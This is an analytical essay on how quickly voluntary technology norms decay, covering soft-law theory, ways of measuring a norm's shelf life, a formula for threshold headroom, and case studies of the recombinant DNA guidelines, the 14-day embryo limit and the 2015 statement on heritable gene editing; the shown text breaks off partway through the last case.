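# How quickly non-binding technology norms decay as capabilities advance

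## What it means for a voluntary norm to decay, and how to measure it

A non-binding norm is a stated rule that its adherents accept but that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Lawyers call such rules soft law, unlike the hard law of statutes and treaties. Governments, scientists and companies have often used them to restrain a new technology. Molecular biologists held off on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, space agencies adopted a rule that dead satellites should leave low orbits within 25 years, and the companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on which dangerous abilities they will test for. The technology keeps improving after people adopt a norm, and it is an open question how long the norm continues to restrain them.

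Scholars define soft law differently. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, include any non-binding promise that creates expectations about future conduct, along with non-binding interpretations of binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a sliding scale with three dimensions: how binding a rule is, how precise it is, and whether a third party has the authority to interpret it. On that scale, a binding treaty in vague language is partly soft. For studying decay, the cruder test of whether anyone can enforce a rule is more useful, because it gives a date on which a voluntary rule became enforceable.

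Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, uses a stricter definition that is standard in political science: "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". She points out that announcing a norm is not enough to create one, because others have to share it. By that standard, a safety policy that one company writes for itself is barely a norm. The looser definition includes it, since the company has stated and accepted a rule that outsiders may be relying on.

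### Why anyone chooses a promise that nobody can enforce

States choose informal agreements mostly for speed and ease. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, explains that these agreements need no ratification, that diplomats can reach them quickly and quietly, and that the parties can later alter or even renounce them. Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, finds similar reasoning in American technology policy, where officials rely on guidance documents and codes of conduct because statutes cannot keep up with the products (the "pacing problem").

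Ease of renunciation is on the list of *advantages*. In Guzman and Meyer's theory, states that doubt today's rule will suit tomorrow's circumstances may want a rule that a party can break with only a light penalty, because a breach is sometimes the quickest way to make everyone update a bad rule. The light penalty also helps a party that simply wants to cheat, so soft law makes both kinds of breach more likely. Some of what looks like decay is therefore flexibility that the parties wanted from the start. They may also choose a weak promise because punishment is wasteful, since a state's loss of reputation hurts that state without benefiting the one it wronged.

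Companies also restrain themselves to prevent regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that do just enough to make a campaign for regulation not worth its cost. Using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, they found that a greater threat led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined.

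Once the promise exists, reputation and reciprocity provide much of the enforcement that a court otherwise would. The SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons is an example of reciprocity. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. As Guzman and Meyer recount, the Reagan administration disavowed ratification in 1982 but pledged to respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides applied them for several years. By June 1985, Reagan was accusing the Soviets of testing a forbidden missile, and he reserved the right to respond in proportion. Reputation is less dependable than reciprocity because outsiders often cannot see whether anyone has broken the rule.

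The threat of law keeps a company to its promise as long as the threat is credible. The work by Maxwell and colleagues suggests that companies would show less restraint if legislators lost interest.

A voluntary norm can also hold because keeping it requires little sacrifice. A promise not to do what nobody can yet do requires none. Many technology norms begin in roughly this condition, and progress removes this support more directly than any other.

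### Four ways of decaying, and two changes that are not decay

A norm decays when it loses practical force, whether through breach, outgrowing, weakening or withdrawal. Breach is the familiar case, in which an adherent does what it promised not to do or fails to do what it promised.

A norm can also lose its force while everyone follows its exact terms, because the technology has outgrown them. The clearest example is a binding law, the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) to train it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed one ten times higher. A fixed threshold thus applies to more and more models, which could strain the regulator and burden developers of less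 risky systems. It can also miss gains in ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them count the computation used in training and none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A developer can therefore raise a model's abilities by using more computation at inference, without coming any nearer to the threshold. A voluntary threshold would become outdated in the same way, since none of this depends on the rule being law.

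Adherents weaken a norm when they rewrite it to demand less, and withdraw it when they drop it openly or let it lapse.

It is hard to establish that a voluntary norm has weakened, because a single revision can tighten one clause and loosen another. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had become vaguer or weaker from one version to the next, without clear justification. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from backsliding when a company publishes neither a log of its changes nor the reasons for them.

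Two other changes can look like the end of a norm but are not decay. One is a revision that makes the rule stricter or updates an outdated threshold so that it applies again. The other is hardening, in which a voluntary norm becomes a legal duty or a condition of funding or licensing. The voluntary version may then disappear, but only because something stronger has replaced it. Lawyers have long noticed that soft law can prepare the way for binding law, as Shaffer and Pollack describe, and Finnemore observes that many professional norms in computing began as best practice and ended up in statutes. Hardening can also be partial. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own published framework, so the state enforces rules that the company wrote, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

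### The dispute over whether norms die

In *How Norms Die*, Fazal and Gunitsky remark that political scientists have tended to study how norms emerge and spread, and much less how they disappear. The best-known model, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's "norm life cycle", runs from a norm's emergence to the point where people follow it without thinking, and does not cover decay.

In *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012), Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn traced the erosion of norms to breaches that nobody punishes. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they used six cases to ask why some contested norms disappear while others only shrink in scope. Challengers make headway only if they are stronger than the norm's defenders. The outcome then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. People can reinterpret a vague norm in stable surroundings, so it survives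 with a narrower scope, but a precise norm in changing surroundings leaves no room for reinterpretation and disappears. A rule that sets a number for a fast-moving technology meets both conditions for disappearing.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject the description of norms as dying. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states should declare their wars. In each case they found obsolescence, replacement or modification instead of death. They argue that norms sit inside larger structures of other norms and can recover from long periods of disobedience, so the rate of compliance is not a reliable measure of a norm's strength.

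The mercenary case can be read either way. The 2012 paper counted that norm as gone. Nine years later Petersohn, who co-wrote it, described in *The anti-mercenary norm and the market for combat force* (2021) a trade in combat services that had grown since 2013 despite the norm. In Petersohn's account, the norm had not been revised, and all parties found it in their interest to keep up a façade of compliance. That façade suggests the norm still had some force, since people do not usually bother to hide that they are breaking a rule that has none.

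A good part of this quarrel is about the word "die". Percy and Sandholtz mean by it that a norm ceases to exist in any form, which is a very high bar. Someone who was relying on the old rule has lost its protection whether the rule died or merely became obsolete, and "decay" in the sense of lost practical force covers both. But their evidence does rule out a tempting shortcut, namely treating the first breach as the date of death. (Whether their optimism carries over to new technology is less clear. The norms they studied have a dense body of law and custom around them, and a company policy that is two years old has very little.)

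A breach alone proves little about whether a norm is decaying. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) proposes looking at how people argue about the norm. Disputes over whether it applies to a new situation are normal and tend to make it more specific, but disputes over whether anyone should obey it at all are dangerous. On their account, a norm is eroding when breaches become widespread and its adherents no longer call them breaches. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), a later comparison of six norms, supports the distinction between the two kinds of dispute, provided that disputes about application do not become permanent.

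The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in *death to norms* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, distinguished claiming that a norm no longer applies from breaking it and denying having done so. She was not convinced that anyone had yet shown the open claim to do more damage, and she suggested that a breach might harm the offender's standing but leave the norm unchanged.

*Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that assessments of how robust a norm is still vary widely depending on the concepts used, and have often led to competing conclusions.

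### Four measures of shelf life

It follows that a norm's shelf life, the time from its adoption to its decay, means little unless the measure comes with it. Four measures are practical, and all of them start the clock at adoption:

- *Time to first revision* ends when the adherents first change the text, in either direction.
- *Time to bite* ends when someone can first do what the norm forbids or limits.
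- *Time to first known breach* ends with the first violation that outsiders can establish.
- *Time to weakening or withdrawal* ends when the adherents make the rule less demanding or drop it.

Revision is the easiest measure to date but the least informative, since a prompt revision may be a sign of good maintenance rather than decay. Time to bite, or how long it takes for the restricted capability to arrive, doesn't measure conduct, but it determines how to interpret the other measures. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, where conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule *causes* the conduct. Before a norm bites, compliance is perfect but provides no evidence of effectiveness. One year of compliance after the capability arrives is therefore stronger evidence that a norm is effective than ten years of compliance before.

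Because the third measure counts only known breaches and misses secret ones, it can overstate the time to a breach but never understate it. Breach is also often a matter of degree, and a company that does half of what it promised has no obvious date of breach. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, and the scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%.

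Only a minimum shelf life is known for a norm still in force. If governments adopted a norm in January 2020 and it was intact in December 2026, its shelf life is at least 83 months. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Leaving these norms out makes shelf lives look too short, because they are disproportionately the durable ones. Treating their current age as their final age has the same effect. Suppose three norms lapsed after two, three and four years, and two more are still in force after six and ten. The three lapsed norms lasted three years on average. Including the other two as if they ended today raises the average to five years, which is still too low. The median for all five is four years however long the other two last, because both have already passed that age.

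### Headroom and the time to bite

Time to bite is the one measure that simple arithmetic can forecast. Call the best capability at the time of writing C, and let the rule take effect at H times that level. H is the headroom. If capability doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at C × 2^(t/d). The rule takes effect when this equals H × C. The C cancels, and what remains is

t = d × log₂(H)

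where log₂(H) is the number of doublings needed to multiply capability by H. With a headroom of 16 that is four doublings. If each takes 6 months, the technology reaches the rule after 24 months; if each takes 24 months, after 96.

| Headroom (H) | Doublings needed | Months if d = 6 | Months if d = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| 256 | 8 | 48 | 192 |

Extra headroom adds surprisingly little time. Going from 16 to 32 adds only one doubling, and if capability doubles every 6 months, a drafter who wanted 96 months would need a headroom of 65,536. The pace of progress matters far more. A drafter who expects capability to double every 24 months when it actually doubles every 6 will overestimate the time available by a factor of four.

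Real thresholds vary widely in headroom. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took 10^25 operations as the training frontier at the time and considered thresholds above it (10^26), at it, and below it (10^24). The highest has a headroom of 10, so training runs would reach it in about 20 months at the faster pace and 80 at the slower. A threshold at the frontier has a headroom of 1 and takes effect immediately. A threshold below the frontier applies to models that already exist, which is cautious but possibly needlessly burdensome.

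The formula forecasts when a rule will start to constrain its adherents, but not how they will respond. Politics can end a norm long before that point or sustain it long after. In January 2025, a new US administration revoked its predecessor's federal AI safety requirements without waiting for any model to cross a capability threshold. The formula also leaves out competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut AI companies that spend on safety, so voluntary commitments are under steady pressure to erode. That pressure is likely to be greatest just as a rule starts to constrain what companies do.

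Steady doubling is also a simplifying assumption. Capability may grow slowly for years and then jump, and if a new method multiplies it by 16 in one step, that step uses up the 96 months a rule seemed to have left.

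## Recombinant DNA: from the 1974 moratorium to the NIH Guidelines

In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists in the United States asked colleagues around the world to hold off on experiments that several laboratories could already do, so anyone who followed the norm was giving up research from the first day.

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms in a test tube and putting the result into a host cell that copies it. The usual host was the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a harmful gene that escaped from a laboratory might spread. As Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) recount in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the worry became urgent at a conference in June 1973, where Herbert Boyer described how researchers had joined two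 plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The conference chairs wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to form a committee.

The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were judging potential rather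 than demonstrated risk.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so that claim is based on the absence of known violations. Still, there was some temptation to cheat. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague's suspicion that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and were now using a moratorium to keep everyone else out.

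The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead if researchers matched the containment to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment and keeps the pause for a few cases, such as DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and genes for toxins. It also recommends that protection be strictest at the start and then move up or down with the evidence, and that scientists reassess the risks at yearly workshops.

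### How the Guidelines worked

NIH had already created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. The committee spent more than a year turning the Asilomar conclusions into detailed rules, which NIH (1976) put into force on 23 June 1976 for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The rules were stricter than those the scientists had proposed for themselves.

Each permitted experiment received one rating for physical containment and another for biological containment, as Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. Physical containment ran from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (a sealed facility for the most dangerous organisms). Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken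 the bacterium or the DNA carrying the foreign genes so that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3 they had to confirm this in animals.

A researcher who wanted to clone random fragments of bird DNA, for example, needed P3 and EK2. If a fragment was 99% pure and free of harmful genes, the researcher could go down one step on either scale. Primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do the work. NIH also barred six classes of experiment, including the release of any recombinant organism into the environment.

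The investigator estimated the hazard, and a committee at the investigator's own institution certified that the facilities were adequate. NIH's grant reviewers then checked both judgments and could refer disputes to RAC. The Guidelines also required that they be re-examined at least once a year.

### What NIH relaxed, and on what evidence

The first full revision took effect on 22 December 1978. It lowered many requirements and added a procedure for amendments. NIH had to publish any proposal 30 days before RAC met, RAC debated it in public, and the NIH director decided. A week after the revision took effect, NIH added 14 members to the committee, six of them non-biologists. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, dates each of the changes.

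NIH then relaxed the Guidelines quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the containment required for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. It extended this change to other host cells in November, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12. By then two prominent biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, wanted to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. RAC refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

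Whether or not this was decay, the pressure to relax the rules certainly came partly from competition. In February 1976, before NIH had issued its rules, a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, was already treating them as the strictest that could be necessary. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that the committee planned its risk experiments partly to loosen the rules. In late 1977 the committee joined a French commission in approving an experiment with viral DNA in a P3 laboratory, when American scientists could do such work only at the stricter P4 level. EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, argued the European case at NIH's public hearing that December, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies still barred in the United States.

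Just over a month later, virologists from the United States and six European countries met at Ascot in England. They concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky. NIH adopted most of their recommendations. EMBO's own experiment later supported their conclusion. None of the recombinant molecules tested, which contained DNA from the mouse virus polyoma, was as infective as the viral DNA alone. But EMBO's committee could not cite those results until February 1980, over a year after NIH had relaxed the rules on viral DNA. In 1978, NIH was relying on expert judgment, much of it from people who wanted to do the experiments.

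Even so, most of the relaxation looks like learning. The Asilomar participants had said in advance that they would start strict and adjust, and the polyoma experiment could have found a hazard. RAC also loosened the rules one class of experiment at a time and declined to make them voluntary. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had no experiments of its own to protect, reached a similar view in 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reports that the office found the early fears of accidentally creating dangerous microbes and letting them escape largely ill-founded, but wanted strict controls to continue for work on pathogens. Competition probably brought the relaxation forward, but does not seem to have led to a wrong decision.

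### Was it self-regulation?

Asilomar is known as the model case of scientists governing themselves. *Pathogen Security* gives the usual account, in which scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. That account is fair for 1974 and 1975, when the only sanction was the opinion of colleagues, but it fits the period after June 1976 much less well.

Scientists wrote most of the rules, and NIH, which funded the great majority of recombinant DNA projects, could withhold money from anyone who broke them. Other federal agencies soon required their grantees to follow the same rules. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that takes any federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow the Guidelines in all such research, whoever pays for it. The norm had thus become binding for most academic scientists 23 months after the letter.

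Private firms are the better test of voluntary restraint, since the funding condition did not bind them. Johnson reports that most of industry chose to comply. Nobody was auditing the firms, however, and they had a good reason to behave. In 1977 four congressional committees held hearings on bills that ranged from licensing laboratories to banning the research until someone had assessed the risks. Two bills cleared committee in their respective houses, though neither reached a floor vote. A bill of January 1980 would have made companies notify the government of their work in genetic engineering, but Congress never acted on it. Several states and local governments did pass their own rules. (The National Library of Medicine's account has none of the proposed laws passing at any level, but Johnson was writing at the time, and *Innovation in biosafety oversight* also mentions municipal rules.)

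This pattern fits Maxwell and colleagues' finding that companies restrain themselves more when they expect regulation. It can't show what companies would have done without the threat of regulation, because that threat faded in the same years that NIH was making compliance less burdensome.

Critics also object to what the scientists left off the agenda. *A Controversy On Tape* describes a discussion that began among a small circle of scientists and left open larger questions about moving genes between species and engineering human beings. The Office of Technology Assessment (1981) noted that, after the first Guidelines came out, there were complaints of too little public involvement. NIH had held a public hearing in February 1976, but it added the six non-biologists to RAC only after the main structure was in place.

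The critics have a strong case on ethics, because the Asilomar statement deals only with biohazards. In 1980 the general secretaries of the main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic bodies in the United States protested that no government agency was addressing the fundamental ethical questions. A presidential commission replied that oversight of the biohazards was adequate, but its report *Splicing Life* (1982) took up the ethics of altering human genes.

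In June 1982, RAC voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. The members reasoned that the Biological Weapons Convention, which had come into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, already covered it (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Their legal point was sound, but the convention has no inspectors, whereas NIH could at least have cut off a grant.

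The narrow agenda probably helped the Guidelines to work. The organisers of Asilomar had picked the part of the problem on which scientists could expect to agree, and left out questions that experiments cannot answer, such as whether people should alter human genes. RAC could find out that a rule was too strict because experiments could show, for example, whether a weakened bacterium survives outside a laboratory.

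### Gene therapy and the current reform

The human questions reached RAC anyway. By 1982 its original work was winding down, and *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* traces how *Splicing Life* suggested a new role for it, reviewing proposals to transfer genes into patients. In April 1983 the committee agreed to help NIH respond to the report, and in January 1984 NIH published a plan under which a subcommittee and then RAC itself would examine each trial. (These were treatments for existing patients, as distinct from changes that children would inherit.)

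In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish RAC. NIH (1997) counted 71 written comments on the plan, from researchers, companies, patients' groups and others, and NIH kept the committee. In 2019 NIH replaced RAC with a body that advises on emerging biotechnologies in general and ended the separate federal review of gene therapy trials, but it kept the Guidelines that RAC had written.

The NIH Guidelines are now due for replacement. NIH (2025) launched a reform of biosafety oversight in September 2025, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy. The new policy would cover known or potential hazards to human health well beyond recombinant DNA, including natural pathogens and toxins, but not genetically modified plants, which the Guidelines cover. Compliance would remain a condition of funding.

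The draft would loosen some rules and tighten others. At present, a local committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment for any project. Under the draft, local committees could do this alone for moderate-risk agents, and a single committee member could approve some kinds of low-risk work (NIH, 2026, table of changes). Institutions would also have to post all their incident reports on a public website.

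Little of this is in force yet, though local committees have had to publish their minutes since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the old Guidelines still apply in December 2026.

### The dates on the four measures

The 1974 moratorium and the 1976 NIH Guidelines need to be timed separately. The Asilomar statement came between them and lasted 16 months, until the stricter Guidelines replaced it.

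| Measure | Pause, from 26 July 1974 | Guidelines, from 23 June 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| First revision | 7 months | 30 months |
| Time to bite | 0 | 0 |
| First known breach | None known | Less than a year |
| Weakening or withdrawal | 7 months, when Asilomar let most work resume | 30 months, when NIH lowered containment |

The known breach took place in early 1977, when researchers cloning the rat insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The journalist Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science* that September.

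Both norms applied to work that scientists could already do, so the moratorium's seven months without a known violation are stronger evidence of restraint than such a short period would otherwise be. The text of the Guidelines was first weakened after 30 months, mostly because of new knowledge. The Guidelines have never lapsed as a framework, so their shelf life, measured to withdrawal, is at least 605 months.

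## Human embryos: the 14-day limit and the 2015 statement on heritable gene editing

The 14-day limit forbids growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. When an American advisory board proposed it in 1979, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for even half that long, so scientists who accepted the limit gave up no experiments for about 37 years. Scientists who observed the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, by contrast, gave up experiments immediately. A later norm on human embryos had no comparable gap between what it ruled out and what scientists could do. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible, for the time being, to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and within three years a scientist had done it.

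### A limit nobody could reach

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978, and governments then had to decide what researchers could do with embryos outside the body. In the United States, the Ethics Advisory Board of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare held eleven hearings in nine cities and read more than 2,000 documents from the public. Its 1979 report cautiously supported embryo research, provided researchers kept no embryo alive past 14 days. Fourteen days seemed more than enough at the time, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* Britain's Warnock committee, a government inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, endorsed the same limit in 1984.

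*Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) sets out the biological basis for the 14-day limit. The primitive streak, the first visible sign of the embryo organising itself into a body, appears at about 14 days. Twinning does not seem to happen after that point, so some people hold that an earlier embryo is not yet an individual. The streak is also easy to check for, because researchers can see it without disturbing the embryo.

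Britain put the limit into law in 1990, making it a criminal offence to go past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Canada, South Korea and Sweden also have it in law. Germany and Italy ban embryo research altogether, and Israel regulates it without naming a limit. In Japan, only some of the guidelines rest on a statute. The limit has only ever been a professional norm in the United States, where researchers cannot spend federal money on embryo research but privately funded laboratories may go past 14 days.

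In those early years, embryos survived for five or six days in a dish. In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, Greely (2022) calls the limit "a truly academic issue" for most of its existence. Matthews and colleagues point out that this made the bargain lopsided, since supporters of embryo research gave up almost nothing while opponents gave up their demand for a complete ban. That probably helped the limit spread. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* finds a version of it in almost every country that explicitly permits embryo research.

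The gap between survival times and the limit was small. Fourteen days is 2.3 to 2.8 times as long as five or six, or less than two doublings. If survival times had doubled every ten years, laboratories would have reached the limit by the mid-1990s. Instead, survival times stayed at about a week for decades and then nearly doubled in one step.

That step came in 2016, from Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou's at Rockefeller University in New York. An embryo normally implants in the womb at about seven days, and conventional methods could not culture it beyond that point. The Cambridge group had worked out how to grow mouse embryos through this stage in a dish by removing the outer coat so that the embryo could attach to the surface. It then adapted the method to human embryos. *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* describes how the Cambridge group also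 taught the method to a member of the New York group so that a second laboratory could check the results.

The human embryos attached and kept developing without maternal tissue, forming an amniotic cavity and a primitive yolk sac. *Mechanisms of human embryo development* puts the longest survival at 13 days, Greely at 12 or 13, and Matthews and colleagues at up to 14. Both teams ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The British team would have broken the law by continuing, but the American team stopped out of respect for the norm, so its decision is better evidence that the norm alone could restrain researchers.

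### What happened once the limit began to bind

The main international rules for this research come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body with nearly 5,000 members. Its 2016 guidelines listed growing embryos past 14 days among prohibited activities. The ISSCR removed it from that list in the next edition, published in May 2021.

The society attached conditions to its permission. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, explain that a project could go ahead only where the public broadly supported such work and local law allowed it. A specialist committee would then have to decide whether the science justified the extra days. Still, the society weakened the limit by replacing a flat prohibition with conditional permission.

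The working group behind the change debated it for 14 months. Most members favoured a longer limit and some dissented, though all of them eventually agreed to lift the ban. One of their reasons was the calendar. The society re-examines its guidelines only every five years, and the group did not want to leave the question until the next round. The review clause therefore forced a decision before anyone had reported growing a human embryo past day 14. (Researchers had kept monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days, so the group had good reason to expect it.)

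The leaders of the two 2016 laboratories took different positions. Brivanlou was a member of the working group. Zernicka-Goetz, like Mary Warnock, thought the limit should not change without more rigorous debate. Others who wanted to keep it argued that scientists had only just become able to study the second week of development, and that they would look untrustworthy if they dropped a compromise as soon as it constrained them.

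In Britain, changing the 14-day limit requires an Act of Parliament. In November 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research, recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Greely's article offers a rationale for a limit of about that length. After four or five weeks, researchers can study tissue from miscarriages and abortions, but earlier embryos are very hard to obtain that way, so the only practical way to observe them is in the laboratory.

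On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, went slightly further and recommended a maximum of 30 days. That would let researchers watch the neural tube (which later becomes the brain and spinal cord) close and the first organs form. Each project that went past 14 days would have its own time limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. The British limit is still 14 days.

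### Embryo models made from stem cells

The 14-day limit is hard to apply to a separate line of research, in which human stem cells, under the right conditions, arrange themselves into structures that resemble early embryos. Researchers make these embryo models without fertilising an egg, so there is no day zero from which to count. The limit's biological marker, the primitive streak, can also be missing. Matthews and colleagues note that a model could imitate gastrulation, the stage at around day 17 when an embryo's cells sort themselves into layers, in under 14 days and without forming a streak.

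The 2021 guidelines exempted these models from the 14-day limit. They required full review for "integrated" models, which contain all the cell types needed to develop further as a whole, but researchers only had to report simpler ones. In August 2025, before the next full revision, the ISSCR (2025) dropped this distinction and asked that every three-dimensional model have a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. It kept the ban on placing a model in a womb and added a ban on growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might be viable.

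The rules became stricter as the models improved, so this was maintenance rather than decay. But the rules now rely on a committee's judgment where they used to rely on a number. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, describe how a project might avoid that judgment for a while. Committees usually review one protocol at a time, so a laboratory could develop the parts of an embryo model under several protocols, none of which obviously leads to an embryo model. Lewis and Holm suggest requiring researchers to consult the committee once they plan to combine the parts.

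### Good design or lack of testing?

Matthews and colleagues suggest that the 14-day limit may have lasted so long largely because people drew it up openly and carefully. But a badly drafted limit would have lasted just as well for the first 37 years, so only the period since 2016 is evidence of whether the design helped.

The evidence from those ten years is fairly good. In 2021 Matthews and colleagues reported that scientists appeared to respect the limit whatever its legal status in their country. A 2024 review, *The beginning of becoming a human*, found that researchers had reported the stopping point of every published experiment. An unpublished experiment could have gone unnoticed. But American laboratories with private money had the opportunity and a scientific motive to exceed the limit, and those who wanted more time campaigned for a new rule instead of ignoring the old one. A clear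 number and a visible marker must have helped, because a laboratory that went too far could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

The 14-day limit has faced only a mild test, though, because few laboratories can do this work and the limit is law in many of the countries where they operate.

The long idle period may have been useful, because a norm can become law and habit before it restricts anyone. Parliament passed the 1990 Act when the limit did not prevent any experiment British researchers could do, and might have found it harder to pass once the limit did. Elsewhere the written rule changed quickly, as Panke and Petersohn would expect of a precise rule when circumstances change. The ISSCR lifted its prohibition five years after the technology came close to the limit, but as far as anyone knows, researchers have still not grown human embryos past 14 days.

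### The 2015 statement and its breach

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child and that child's descendants carry the change. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made this a practical possibility in the 2010s. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee, and Paul Berg, a member, had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

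The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) accepted laboratory research on edited embryos but said that nobody should use them to establish a pregnancy. It called clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular application was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. The statement concluded that no proposed use met these criteria. It called for regular review of the question and for the academies to create a permanent international forum.

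CRISPR was already in wide use and IVF clinics transferred embryos every day, so existing techniques were nearly enough to break the 2015 norm. No one was responsible for applying it, and the statement did not say who would decide that the safety issues were resolved or how to recognise a consensus.

On 26 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (Mullin, 2025) recounts that he altered three embryos to try to make them immune to HIV, then used them to start pregnancies. The summit's organisers called the procedure irresponsible and said it violated international norms. They criticised its weak medical justification, poor study design, failure to protect participants and secrecy. The Chinese government charged him with illegal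 medical practices, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

The organisers' response also loosened the norm. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) repeated that clinical use was irresponsible "at this time", but added that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Its criteria for future use included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and a lack of reasonable alternatives. It replaced the earlier criterion of broad societal consensus with "attention to societal effects" and a remark that public acceptance would probably vary between jurisdictions. The committee also called for an international forum, as its predecessor had three years earlier.

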